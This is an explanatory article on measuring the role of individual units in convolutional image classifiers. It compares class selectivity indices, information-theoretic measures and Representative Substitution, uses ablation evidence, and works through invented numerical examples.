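# Class selectivity and representation similarity as measures of a unit's role in convolutional networks

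## Units in a convolutional network and what it means for one to matter

A convolutional neural network is a program that classifies images by passing them through a stack of layers, each made up of many small pattern detectors called units. Training, rather than a programmer, determines what each unit responds to. To understand how a network reaches its answers, researchers often study its units one at a time. Class selectivity measures how much more strongly a unit responds to images of one class, such as dogs, than to images of the others. Representation similarity measures how much other units in the same layer respond to the same things. Both describe a unit's activity, not whether the network depends on it. Researchers usually test that dependence by switching the unit off, and much of the research on the two measures is about whether either one predicts the result.

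### From an image to class scores

VGG16, which Simonyan and Zisserman described in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014), makes a convenient example because its design is so regular. Its input is a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, stored as three grids of numbers for red, green and blue. The first layer has 64 filters. A filter is a small block of numbers called weights, here three wide, three high and three deep, with one sheet for each colour. The network lays the filter over one spot in the image, multiplies each weight by the value underneath, adds up the products and adds one more learned number, the bias. Then it shifts the filter by a pixel and repeats the sum, until it has covered the whole image. For filter $k$ with weights $F^{(k)}$ and bias $b^{(k)}$, input channels $c$ and position $(i,j)$:

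$$z^{(k)}_{ij} = b^{(k)} + \sum_{c}\sum_{u}\sum_{v} F^{(k)}_{c,u,v}\,X_{c,\,i+u-1,\,j+v-1}, \qquad a^{(k)}_{ij} = \max\left(0,\, z^{(k)}_{ij}\right)$$

The right-hand step, which turns every negative sum into zero, is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. (The "unit" in that name refers to the function.) Suppose a filter on a single grey channel, with no bias, has −1 in its left column, 0 in the middle and 1 on the right. Over a patch that is dark (0) on the left and bright (1) on the right, the sum is 3. Over the mirror image of that patch, the sum is −3, which the ReLU turns into 0, so the filter detects only one of these two kinds of vertical edge.

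The outputs of one filter over all positions form a grid called the feature map, which textbooks such as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) also call an activation map. Sixty-four filters give 64 feature maps, and each filter in the next layer spans all 64. Each further layer also draws on a wider patch of the image: two stacked layers of 3-by-3 filters cover 5 by 5 pixels, and three cover 7 by 7. VGG16 shrinks its maps at five points by keeping only the largest value in each 2-by-2 square (max-pooling). This reduces them from 224 positions on a side to 7, while the number of maps in a layer grows from 64 to 512. The 13 convolutional layers have 4,224 feature maps in all.

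Three fully connected layers follow. Each neuron in them takes a weighted sum of all the outputs of the previous layer, instead of sliding a filter across them. The first two layers have 4,096 neurons each, and the last has 1,000, one for each class. A final step, softmax, turns the 1,000 scores into probabilities that add up to one. Training adjusts all the weights in small steps to lower the loss, which for a single image is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the right class.

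A *unit* is either a whole feature map in a convolutional layer or a single neuron in a fully connected one. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) use the word this way in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, and later work on selectivity largely follows them, though some papers use channel, kernel or neuron for the same thing. A unit's activation is its output for a given image. A neuron outputs one number, while a feature map is a grid of numbers that researchers average over all positions when they need a single value.

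Units at different depths respond to different features. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, describe early units that respond to edges, intermediate units that respond to complex textures, and final-layer units that respond to object-like images. They add that the intermediate units do not always have a description that makes sense to a person.

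Batch normalization and dropout are training techniques that affect how a network's computation is distributed across its units. Batch normalization, which Ioffe and Szegedy introduced in *Batch Normalization* (2015), rescales each feature map just before the ReLU. It subtracts the map's mean over all positions in a small batch of training images, divides by the standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. After training, the mean and standard deviation are fixed. Dropout, which Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues described in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012), sets each hidden unit's output to zero with probability one half each time a training image is presented, so that no unit can depend on particular others being present.

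### Datasets and network families

Research in this area often uses the same few image collections. MNIST has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes, all in colour and 32 by 32 pixels. ImageNet, in its usual form, has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes and 50,000 for validation. Tiny ImageNet is a version with fewer classes and smaller images. *Places* (2016) is a database of 10 million photographs of scenes rather than objects, and one common subset has 1.6 million training images in 365 classes.

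A multilayer perceptron (MLP) has only fully connected layers and therefore no feature maps. AlexNet, which first showed the potential of convolution on large image sets, has 8 layers and 60 million parameters. VGG16 has 16 layers with weights and 138 million parameters. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced the ResNet family, whose ImageNet versions have 18 to 152 layers. A ResNet groups its layers into blocks of two or three and adds each block's input to its output through a shortcut, so the input still gets through when a unit inside the block is switched off.

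### Ablation

Ablating a unit means fixing its output so that it no longer depends on the image, while leaving the rest of the network alone. The unit's importance is the difference in performance between the intact and ablated networks. Morcos and colleagues ablate units one at a time to compare them, and in growing groups to see how many units a network can lose before its accuracy collapses.

The result depends on which value replaces a feature map's activations. Morcos and colleagues compared zero with the feature map's own mean over the training set, using convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. The mean did considerably more damage, even though it seems the more neutral choice.

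In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish two ways ablation can hurt a network. In *deletion*, later layers lose the information the unit's value carried about the particular image. In *spoofing*, the replacement value carries false information, which later layers then use. Suppose a unit has an activation of 10 on dog pictures and 0 on everything else, and one picture in ten shows a dog, so its mean activation is 1. Fixing the unit at 0 removes the evidence from the dog pictures and leaves the other pictures unchanged. Fixing it at 1 removes the same evidence and also adds weak evidence of a dog to every other picture, at a level the unit never produces by itself. Something like this probably explains why fixing units at zero does less damage in ReLU networks, where zero is a common output. Morcos and colleagues warn only in general terms that performance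 would probably suffer badly if the fixed value were one the unit hardly ever takes.

In transformers, the architecture behind most language models, the order reverses, and zero does more damage than the mean. Li and Janson ablated components of GPT-2-small, an early language model, on sentences where it has to supply the name of the person who receives something. For each component, they searched for the constant replacement value that least damaged the whole model's predictions. For the median component, this constant did 11 percent of the damage that zero did and 33 percent of the damage that the mean did, so spoofing accounted for most of the measured effect even with the mean. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) gives an intuition for why zero does so much damage in transformers. Every component adds its output to a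 running total that all later components read, so replacing that output with zero can give later components inputs unlike any in training.

A unit's measured importance can depend on how it is ablated. Morcos and colleagues fix the unit's activation at zero, whereas Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, set its weights and bias to zero. Without batch normalization the two methods agree, because the ReLU of zero is zero. With batch normalization between the filter and the ReLU, as in a ResNet, zeroing only the filter leaves a constant output that may well be above zero, because the normalization step still subtracts its stored mean and adds its learned shift. Importance figures from two studies are therefore comparable only if the ablation methods match.

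### Important overall, for one class, or for learning

*Overall importance* is the drop in accuracy over all classes, or the rise in test loss, when a unit is ablated. Zhou and colleagues use accuracy, while Morcos and colleagues use test loss when they compare units. Test loss can reflect damage that accuracy misses. If ablation lowers the probability of the right answer on an image from 0.9 to 0.6, the network still classifies the image correctly and accuracy does not change, but the loss on that image rises from about 0.11 to 0.51.

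*Class importance* is the loss in accuracy on a single class when a unit is ablated. Zhou and colleagues found a unit in an AlexNet trained on Places that responds to beds. Ablating it lowered the network's overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. When every class has the same number of test images, the overall drop is the average of the class drops, so a 23-point loss on one of 365 classes contributes about 0.06 points. A unit can therefore be close to indispensable for one class and barely change overall accuracy. Ablating a unit also slightly raises accuracy on some other classes, and these gains offset the losses in the average.

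Class-level figures are also coarser. Zhou and colleagues had 200 validation images per class for Places and 50 for ImageNet, so a single ImageNet image changes class accuracy by two percentage points. The usual safeguard is to compare the chosen units with random ones. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) makes this comparison in an audio model. It zeroes 26 neurons specific to classical music and jazz and finds that they matter more for classification than random neurons do.

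Both of these kinds of importance concern a finished network. *Importance for learning* is about whether the network needed the unit, or a property of the unit, to become good at its task. Ablation after training cannot show this because, as Leavitt and Morcos argue in *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), it only shows what happens when a unit is removed from a network that was trained with it. They also point out that a vital property may exist in several copies, in which case ablating any one copy has little effect and the property wrongly appears useless.

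A unit can matter early in training but have little effect on the finished network. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet and found that suppressing class-selective units from the start of training harmed the result, while suppressing them from a later point had little effect on final accuracy. An ablation study of the finished network would have missed their earlier role. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) uses another test, retraining the network after ablating individual weights, which measures what the network can do without once it has adjusted.

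### Comparing two rankings

Most of the evidence on selectivity and importance takes the form of a Spearman correlation, which measures how well one ranking of the units agrees with another. It runs from 1 (the same order) through 0 (no tendency either way) to −1 (the reverse order). Here are five invented units, with a selectivity score between 0 and 1 and the accuracy that the network loses when each unit goes:

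| Unit | Selectivity | Accuracy lost (points) | Selectivity rank | Loss rank | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.9 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| B | 0.25 | 1.2 | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| E | 0.90 | 0.1 | 5 | 1 | 16 |

The squared differences add up to 36. With $n$ units and no ties, the correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 36}{5 \times 24} = -0.8$$

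In this made-up layer, the more selective units tend to be less important. The correlation depends only on the units' rank order. It would still be −0.8 if the network lost 12 points without unit B instead of 1.2, so a strong correlation can occur whether the differences in importance are tiny or enormous. Five units is also a very small sample, and 8 of the 120 possible orderings give a correlation of −0.8 or lower. Real layers have tens or hundreds of units, so a correlation this strong is less likely to arise by chance. Combining units from different layers creates another problem. If early layers contain unselective units that matter a lot, and late layers contain selective units that matter little, the combined correlation will be negative even when selectivity and importance are unrelated within every layer.

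Morcos and colleagues found that removing many of the units that respond to a single class has little effect on a network's performance, even though these units appear to be the ones responsible for classification. In *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2018) propose that this is because other units in the same layer respond to the same things.

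## Class selectivity: what the index measures and misses

Testing that proposal requires measuring class selectivity. Much of the research uses the class selectivity index, which Morcos and colleagues modelled on a common neuroscience tool.

### From brain cells to feature maps

A cell in the visual cortex may fire strongly at a bar with one tilt and weakly at a bar at right angles to it. Neuroscientists often express such a preference by dividing the difference between the two responses by their sum. *A Bayes-Markov Neuromorphic Model of Cortical Orientation Selectivity* (2026) uses this formula, in which $R_{pref}$ is the mean response at the preferred orientation and $R_{orth}$ the mean response at right angles to it:

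$$OSI = \frac{R_{pref} - R_{orth}}{R_{pref} + R_{orth}}$$

Morcos and colleagues put image classes in place of orientations. Computing their index for one unit takes four steps:

1. Run the test images through the trained network and, for each image, average the unit's activation over all positions of its feature map.
2. Average these values over all the images of a class. The result is the class-conditional mean activation, one number per class.
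3. Take the highest class mean, $\mu_{max}$, and the mean over all the other classes, $\mu_{-max}$.
4. Divide the difference by the sum.

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

A unit with the same average activation for every class scores 0, and a unit that is active only for images of one class scores 1. In between, the score depends only on the ratio of the unit's mean activation for its top class to its mean activation for the other classes. A ratio of 2 gives 0.33, 3 gives 0.5, 10 gives 0.82 and 100 gives 0.98.

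The index depends only on the ratio of the class means, so multiplying all of a unit's activations by a thousand leaves it unchanged. This invariance is useful because a ReLU network without normalization computes the same function if a filter's weights and bias are doubled and the weights that the next layer applies to its output are halved. A measure that changed under this operation would partly reflect an arbitrary choice of scale. However, the index also ignores how active a unit is. Class means of 5.0 and 0.5 give the same score as 0.005 and 0.0005, even if the next layer gives both units equal weight and the second therefore contributes almost nothing. Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, found that selectivity predicts ablation damage better when combined with a unit's average activity.

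Adding a constant to every activation changes the index, although multiplying by a constant does not. If every activation of the first unit rises by 1, its means become 6.0 and 1.5 and its score drops from 0.82 to 0.6, although the classes are just as easy to tell apart. Negative activations can make the score meaningless. For example, means of 1 and −0.5 give a score of 3. The index therefore works best directly after a ReLU. When Leavitt and Morcos used a variant of the ReLU that lets some negative values through, they first subtracted each unit's minimum activation. They also added $10^{-7}$ to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero for dead units, which never activate. Dead units therefore score 0, the same as units that respond equally to every class.

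### Four invented units

Suppose a test set has ten classes with 1,000 images each, as CIFAR-10 does. A *ten-to-one unit* has a mean activation of 5.0 for one class and 0.5 for each of the other nine. Its index is 4.5 divided by 5.5, or 0.82, and most people would call it selective.

A *half-and-half unit* has an activation of 2 on every image of five classes and 0 on every image of the other five. One of the five tied classes counts as the top class, and the remaining nine have a mean activation of about 0.89. The index is therefore (2 − 0.89)/(2 + 0.89), or about 0.38. Yet the unit separates the two groups of classes perfectly, which might well be useful to later layers. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness: a unit with a little information about every class would have a low index.

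A *rare-cat unit* is active on one cat picture in a hundred and on nothing else. Its mean activation for every other class is zero, so its selectivity index is 1, the highest possible value, even though it is inactive on 99 percent of cat pictures. Leavitt and Morcos give this example, using a unit that is active on ten cat images in the CIFAR-10 test set.

A *ten-breed unit* belongs to a network with 1,000 classes and responds equally to ten of them, perhaps ten breeds of dog. It scores 0.98. For a unit that responds equally to $m$ of $C$ classes and not at all to the rest, the formula reduces to

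$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{C - m}{C + m - 2}$$

A unit that responds equally to 100 of 1,000 classes scores 0.82, the same as the ten-to-one unit, while a unit that responds equally to two of ten classes scores 0.80. An index of 0.8 can therefore describe very different units on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. By contrast, *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026), which studies networks for tabular data, defines a selectivity measure that tends to be higher when the set of concepts is smaller.

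Chance also raises the index when there are many classes. Suppose a unit's activation is unrelated to class, and its standard deviation across images equals its mean. With 50 images per class, as in the ImageNet validation set, the class means will have a standard deviation of about 14 percent of the overall mean, and the largest of 1,000 such means will typically be about 46 percent above average. The unit's index will then be roughly 0.19. On the CIFAR-10 test set, the same calculation gives about 0.02. A low but nonzero index on ImageNet is therefore weak evidence that a unit is class-selective.

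### Information about the class

Mutual information is an obvious alternative, because it counts everything a unit's activation reveals about the class and not just what it reveals about the favourite. If $T$ is the unit's activation and $Y$ the class, it is

$$I(T;Y) = H(T) - H(T \mid Y)$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Ten equally common classes have 3.32 bits of uncertainty. The half-and-half unit removes exactly one of them. The ten-to-one unit, if it has an activation of exactly 5.0 or 0.5 on every image, removes only 0.47, because nine times out of ten it merely rules out one class.

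Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, point out that this can undervalue a unit that recognizes one class among many. With 1,000 classes, a perfect detector for one class would carry just 0.011 bits, since the class it detects so rarely comes up. They therefore propose *Kullback-Leibler selectivity*, which looks at each class separately, measures how far the distribution of the unit's activations on that class departs from its distribution on all images, and keeps the largest value:

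$$\max_{y} D_{KL}\left(P_{T \mid Y=y} \,\|\, P_T\right)$$

The perfect detector would score 9.97 bits on this measure, the maximum for 1,000 equally common classes. The authors describe it as the information-theoretic counterpart of the class selectivity index. Unlike the index, it depends on how often a unit responds to its class, so the rare-cat unit scores only 0.02 bits.

Both quantities require choosing how to sort activations into bins. Amjad and colleagues used two bins, split at zero for ReLU networks, so a neuron counts as either on or off. Using more bins made no significant difference to most of their results. But the choice could matter a great deal for other units. The ten-to-one unit is always above zero, so with this threshold it would carry no information.

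The index and mutual information also disagree in trained networks. Morcos and colleagues measured both in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, four with batch normalization and four without. The networks with batch normalization had clearly lower class selectivity and higher mutual information. Batch normalization seems to favour units that carry some information about several classes over units that carry information about only one. Someone who looked only at the index would wrongly conclude that these units had become less informative about class.

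### The strongest images

Another family of measures considers only the images that activate a unit most. Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, take the top $N = 100$ images and weight each by its activation relative to the unit's maximum. They then find $M$, the smallest number of classes that together account for a chosen share of the total weight, and compute

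$$\gamma = \frac{N - M}{N - 1}$$

$\gamma$ is 1 if all 100 images belong to one class and 0 if they come from 100 different classes. In the experiments the chosen share was 100 percent, so the weights had no effect and a class counted in full even if only one image came from it. A unit whose top images are 61 lighthouses and one image from each of 39 other classes has 40 classes in all and scores 0.61, the same as a unit whose top images are spread evenly over 40 classes. The index also needs a dataset with many classes. With only ten, $M$ can never exceed 10, and no unit could score below 0.91.

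*Precision* is the share of a unit's top images that belong to the most common class among them. The lighthouse unit has a precision of 0.61, and the evenly spread unit has a precision of about 0.03. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) describes how Bolei Zhou and others used precision on networks for recognizing objects and scenes. Zhou's group showed human raters the 60 images that activated a unit most strongly and called the unit an object detector if more than three quarters shared a label. Leavitt and Morcos use as many top images as a class has in the test set, which is 1,000 for CIFAR-10. With that many images, the rare-cat unit has a precision of only 0.11, because it responds to just ten cats and the other 990 places go to images tied at zero, about a tenth of which are cats.

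Precision measured on only 60 images can still be misleading. Gale and colleagues used 721,536 ImageNet photographs, or about 720 per class, so the top 60 cover at most a twelfth of a class. A unit could have perfect precision on those 60 but respond to very few images in the rest of the class, or respond almost as strongly to thousands of images from other classes.

### Hit rates and false alarms

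To check for these errors, Gale and colleagues borrowed measures from signal detection theory. For a given class and threshold, any activation above the threshold counts as a detection. The hit rate, also called recall, is the share of the class's images that activate the unit above the threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the same share for all other images. *Informedness* is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, and *maximum informedness* is its highest value over all classes and thresholds.

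The measures for the four invented units are as follows. The number of top images used to calculate precision equals the number of images in one class, and ties are assumed to divide evenly among the tied images.

| Unit | Selectivity index | Mutual information (bits) | Kullback-Leibler selectivity (bits) | Precision | Maximum informedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-to-one | 0.82 | 0.47 | 3.32 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
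| Half-and-half | 0.38 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Rare-cat | 1.00 | 0.003 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Ten-breed (1,000 classes) | 0.98 | 0.08 | 6.64 | 0.10 | 0.99 |

The index and mutual information rank these four units in opposite orders (Spearman correlation −1). It was easy to choose four units that give this result, and the two measures may not rank real units in fully opposite orders. The table also shows that informedness can be high for a unit whose detections are mostly wrong, because with many classes even a low false-alarm rate can produce many false alarms. The ten-breed unit scores 0.99 because its false alarms come from only nine of the 999 other classes, yet nine out of ten of its detections are wrong.

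Gale and colleagues ran their comparison on AlexNet, recording its activations for ImageNet photographs that it classified correctly. Using only these photographs should, if anything, make the units look better than they are. The analysis covered 233 of the 256 feature maps in the last convolutional layer and about 5,000 of the 8,192 neurons in the two fully connected layers before the output. Precision and the class selectivity index both gave misleadingly high estimates of selectivity. Even the most selective units were poor object detectors, with a low hit rate, a high false-alarm rate, or both.

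None of the units came close to the "grandmother cells" that Bowers and others had found in recurrent networks, which process a sequence of inputs step by step. Those cells responded more strongly to every member of one category than to any non-member. They emerged when the network had to hold several words in memory at once, but not when it learned words one at a time. An image classifier processes one picture at a time, so such units may be less useful to it.

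The same study also tested activation maximization, which adjusts an input image by gradient steps until it strongly activates a chosen unit. To keep the images realistic, the researchers generated them with a second network and adjusted that network's input rather than the pixels. They made 100 images for each unit and asked people what they saw. Few hidden units had images that people could interpret as a particular object.

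Finally, Gale and colleagues examined some units in the image classifiers VGG-16 and GoogLeNet that earlier researchers had labelled as object detectors using network dissection. This method compares the area where a unit's feature map is active with the area that a concept occupies in the picture. It labels the unit a detector if the overlap exceeds 4 percent of the two areas combined, a lenient standard. These units, too, had poor hit rates and high false-alarm rates.

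This is good evidence that the hidden units Gale and colleagues examined are not object detectors in any strict sense, but much weaker evidence against using the index to compare units, since a graded measure need not identify detectors. Leavitt and Morcos concede that the index measures information imperfectly, but defend it as an intuitive way to find class-selective units. The index is also differentiable, so they can use it during training. They avoid measures that relate a unit's activity to the accuracy of the network's output, because these would mix up selectivity with the performance they want to explain.

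A unit can also be useful even if it is a poor detector by itself. If a unit is active for 60 percent of the images in a class and for 10 percent of all others, its activity multiplies the odds of that class by six. If three such units make independent errors, the odds are multiplied by 216 when all three are active, which raises the probability of a class from one in 1,000 to about 18 percent. If the three units are near-copies of each other, the second and third add almost nothing. No measure of a single unit can distinguish these two cases.

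### Recent comparisons

Newer work has not settled which measure to use. *Selective Is Selective, or Not?* (Lado and Dobs, 2025) compared four measures of face selectivity in a VGG-16 network trained to recognize both faces and objects. One was a ratio index like that of Morcos and colleagues, with a cutoff of 0.3, which a unit reaches when it responds roughly twice as strongly to faces as to other things. The second, d-prime, divides the difference in mean response by the spread of the responses. The other two were statistical tests of whether the responses to faces are reliably higher.

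Lado and Dobs classed up to 20 percent of units at single positions within feature maps as face-selective with the ratio index, and at most 3 percent with any other index. For whole feature maps, d-prime gave the largest share, up to 35 percent. Fewer feature maps counted as selective when activations were averaged over the map than when they were summarized by the maximum or another measure that gives strong activations more weight, probably because an average dilutes a sharp response to something small. On a 7-by-7 map, an activation of 49 at one position and 0 elsewhere has the same average as an activation of 1 everywhere. Because the class selectivity index averages over the map, it may miss some units that respond sharply to one small part of an object.

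Lado and Dobs then used each of the four measures to choose 96 feature maps, and trained a simple classifier on each set's activations to identify the faces of 100 people. Accuracy was very similar for all four sets. The measures disagree about which units are selective, but the sets of units chosen with them can contain much the same information.

*TopoNets* (2025) uses a *t*-statistic, which divides the difference in means by its standard error and so accounts for the spread that the class selectivity index ignores. But the standard error shrinks as the number of images grows, so a *t*-statistic measures how certain a preference is more than how strong it is. If the rare-cat unit's ten activations are equal, its *t* is about 3.2 on the CIFAR-10 test set, and the same unit would have a *t* of about 10 on a set ten times larger.

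The proportion of units that are selective can also vary independently of how strongly selective they are. *Category-Selective Neurons in Deep Networks* (2025) compares a ResNet with CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text. CLIP had a higher proportion of category-selective units, but their selectivity was weaker.

### Selectivity rises with depth

By most of these measures, units deeper in a network tend to be more class-selective. Morcos and colleagues found this with their index in an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 and in a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet. A plausible reason is that the edges and colours that activate early units occur in pictures of almost everything, so the class means of these units are close together, though not necessarily identical. A unit that detects green might have a mean of 1.2 on frogs and 0.8 on everything else, which gives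 it an index of 0.2 even though it doesn't recognize frogs in any useful sense.

Rafegas and colleagues measured selectivity in each layer of VGG-M, an ImageNet network with five convolutional layers. They report no class selectivity overall in the shallow layers, although they found one unit in the second layer that was highly selective for digital clocks. In the third layer, about 5 percent of units were quite selective. In the fifth, more than half had an index above 0.6, meaning their top 100 images came from at most about 40 of the 1,000 classes, and 20 percent had top images from fewer than 20 classes. Colour selectivity fell with depth, from 40 percent of units in the first layer and 30 percent in the second to around 20 percent in the deeper ones. A unit with no class preference can therefore still be very selective for another property, such as colour.

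The mean index is not typically high. Leavitt and Morcos found a mean of 0.22 in a ResNet20 and 0.35 in a network similar to VGG16. Both networks were trained on CIFAR-10, and the means exclude the output layer, whose units have to be class-selective. At an index of 0.22, a unit's mean response to its top class is about 1.6 times its mean response to the other classes, and at 0.35 it is about twice as large.

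The rise in selectivity with depth is less general than these results suggest. In Lado and Dobs's comparison, only the ratio index showed a clear increase in face selectivity in deeper layers. Amjad and colleagues found that mutual information and Kullback-Leibler selectivity generally increased with depth in fully connected networks trained on MNIST and on FashionMNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. The pattern was less clear for CIFAR-10, where they increased slightly from the second to the fourth hidden layer. Amjad and colleagues suspect that many neurons in these layers were inactive or uninformative.

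Selectivity may depend on model size as well as depth. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) studied neurons whose activation patterns recur in independently trained models. In vision models with 80 million to 5 billion parameters, these shared neurons became more selective as the models grew, while the rest remained less selective. The models were transformers, not convolutional networks, and a vision-language model judged each neuron's selectivity from its top 20 images, so the result, like precision, doesn't account for how the neuron responds to other images.

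The mutual information between individual neurons and the class increases with depth, even though a whole layer can never contain more information about the class than the previous layer, its only input. Amjad and colleagues explain that much of the information in shallow layers is available only from several neurons together, whereas individual neurons in deeper layers carry it by themselves. They take this as a sign that deeper neurons are more redundant, and simple arithmetic supports the idea. If each of 100 neurons in a layer carried 0.47 bits about which of ten classes an image belongs to, the total would be 47 bits, but the class label contains only 3.32 bits, so most of the neurons' information would have to overlap.

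## Representation similarity: whether other units respond to the same image

When units in a layer carry overlapping information, one may be able to replace another. Chen and colleagues test for this with Representative Substitution (RS). They construct an image that strongly activates one unit, show it to the network, and count how many units in the same layer respond to it even more strongly. They take a high count as a sign that the unit is easy to replace. Other measures of representation similarity compare units over many real images, and their results can differ greatly from those of RS.

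### Finding a unit's preferred image

The image comes from activation maximization, which Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced. The search starts from random noise. At each step, the gradient shows how a small change to each pixel would raise or lower the unit's activation, and the search moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises it. The network's weights stay fixed throughout. The search stops when the activation hardly increases any more. If $a_i(x)$ is the activation of unit $i$ on image $x$, the goal is

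$$x^*_i = \arg\max_{\|x\| = \rho} a_i(x)$$

Here $\|x\|$ is the norm of the image, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values, and $\rho$ is a fixed number. Without such a limit there may be no maximum, because doubling the contrast of an edge can double an edge detector's response. Erhan and colleagues rescale the image after every step to the average norm of the images in the dataset. For a unit in the first layer, which computes a weighted sum of pixels, the best image is proportional to the filter.

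Chen and colleagues also start from noise, but they don't specify a limit on the image, a step size or a stopping rule beyond a few iterations, all of which could affect the result. Erhan and colleagues tried nine random starts per unit. On handwritten digits and 12-by-12 patches of photographs, most starts led to roughly the same image, but on 20-by-20 patches the search no longer converged to a single best image. Their networks were not convolutional classifiers, so this is only weak evidence about what happens in one. But CIFAR-10 images are larger still, and a unit with several preferred images could have several RS values.

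If a ReLU unit is inactive on the starting image, its gradient is zero and the search cannot begin. Erhan and colleagues avoid this by maximizing the unit's weighted sum before any nonlinearity. Chen and colleagues don't specify which value they maximize, only that they analyse positive outputs.

An image that strongly activates one unit may strongly activate many others too. Chen and colleagues therefore propose *independent activation maximization*, which subtracts the mean activation of the other units in the layer. With $N$ units in the layer, it is

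$$\text{IAM}(i) = \arg\max_x \left( a_i(x) - \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} a_j(x) \right)$$

Averaging over the other units gives each one little weight in the objective. In a layer of 64 units, raising the target unit's activation by 1 improves the objective by 1, while lowering one other unit's activation by 1 improves it by only 1/63. The search will mostly avoid features that activate many units at once, but a few other units can still respond strongly. That may be why Chen and colleagues found RS only slightly lower with this version than with the plain one.

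### Counting the stronger responses

The finished image then goes back through the network, and RS is the share of units in the layer whose activation exceeds the target's:

$$\text{RS}(i) = \frac{\left|\{\,j : a_j(x^*_i) > a_i(x^*_i)\,\}\right|}{N}$$

Suppose a layer has eight units. The target unit has an activation of 3.0 on its own image, and the others have 4.1, 3.5, 2.0, 1.2, 0.4, 0 and 0. Two of them exceed 3.0, so RS is 2/8, or 0.25. The size of the differences doesn't matter, so RS would still be 0.25 if the 4.1 were 41, or if the 2.0 were 2.99.

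Other units can respond more strongly than the target unit to the target's own image, because activation maximization looks for the image that most activates the target without comparing its activation with those of other units. A unit whose activations are generally small can have a lower activation than several others even on the image that activates it most.

Unlike the class selectivity index, RS needs no labels, and it needs no real images either. Chen and colleagues see this as an advantage because the result does not depend on the choice of classes or on a limited sample of images. The drawback is that RS depends on a single synthetic image, which may not resemble anything in the training data. If a unit responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, RS may reflect only the feature that the search happened to find.

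For convolutional layers, Chen and colleagues also don't say how they reduce a feature map to the single number that the formula requires, so anyone trying to reproduce the published RS values has to guess. The survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) doesn't settle the matter, because it also states the standard formula for a unit with one activation value. The choice can change the result. If the target has an activation of 12 at one position of a 4-by-4 map and 0 elsewhere, and another unit has an activation of 1 everywhere, the other unit counts as a substitute when the maps are reduced to their means (0.75 and 1) but not when they are reduced to their maxima (12 and 1).

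A unit that responds more strongly to an image also does not necessarily respond in a similar way. Chen and colleagues show images for one class-selective unit and for two units that respond more strongly than it does to its own image. The images for those two units contain the selective unit's pattern along with other features, which fits the idea of substitution. But a unit with an activation of 5 on every image would count as a substitute for every unit whose peak is below 5, even though it carries no information about the image.

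Nine years earlier, Erhan and colleagues guarded against this problem with a normalization step that RS lacks. They also fed each unit's preferred image to other units, but they normalized each unit's responses across all the images to discount units that respond to a great many patterns. After normalization, most images were fairly specific to the unit they came from.

### Rescaling a unit

Doubling a ReLU unit's output and halving its outgoing weights doesn't change the network's function or the unit's class selectivity index, but it can completely change representation similarity.

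In the eight-unit example, doubling the target's output doesn't change which image maximizes it, so the plain method finds the same image. The target's activation on that image is now 6.0, which no other unit exceeds, so RS falls from 0.25 to 0. Halving the original output instead gives an activation of 1.5, which three units exceed, so RS is 0.375. At a tenth of the original output, five units exceed the target and RS is 0.625. Fixing the unit at zero does the same damage in all of these networks, because the next layer loses the same contribution each time. RS alone therefore cannot determine a unit's importance.

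With independent activation maximization, the image may change because doubling the target's activation gives it more weight relative to the others. A perfect search would still find an image that activates the original unit at 3.0 or more. The doubled activation would then be at least 6.0, although some other units might respond even more strongly to the new image. If pixel values are bounded, so are the other units' activations, and a large enough scaling factor brings RS to 0 in this version too.

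*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), a survey, describes this well-known freedom for ReLU and similar functions, along with a separate one for batch normalization, which removes any change in the scale of the values it receives. Safaai, Landau and colleagues (2026), in *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability*, tested the second kind on three types of convolutional network trained on CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. They rescaled filters and let batch normalization cancel the change. The rescaled networks' top predictions matched those of the originals on 99.9 percent of images, but the ranking of units by the variance of their raw outputs had a rank correlation of only 0.26 with the original ranking (Kendall's tau, which like Spearman's runs from −1 to 1). When the variance was measured after batch normalization, the two rankings were identical.

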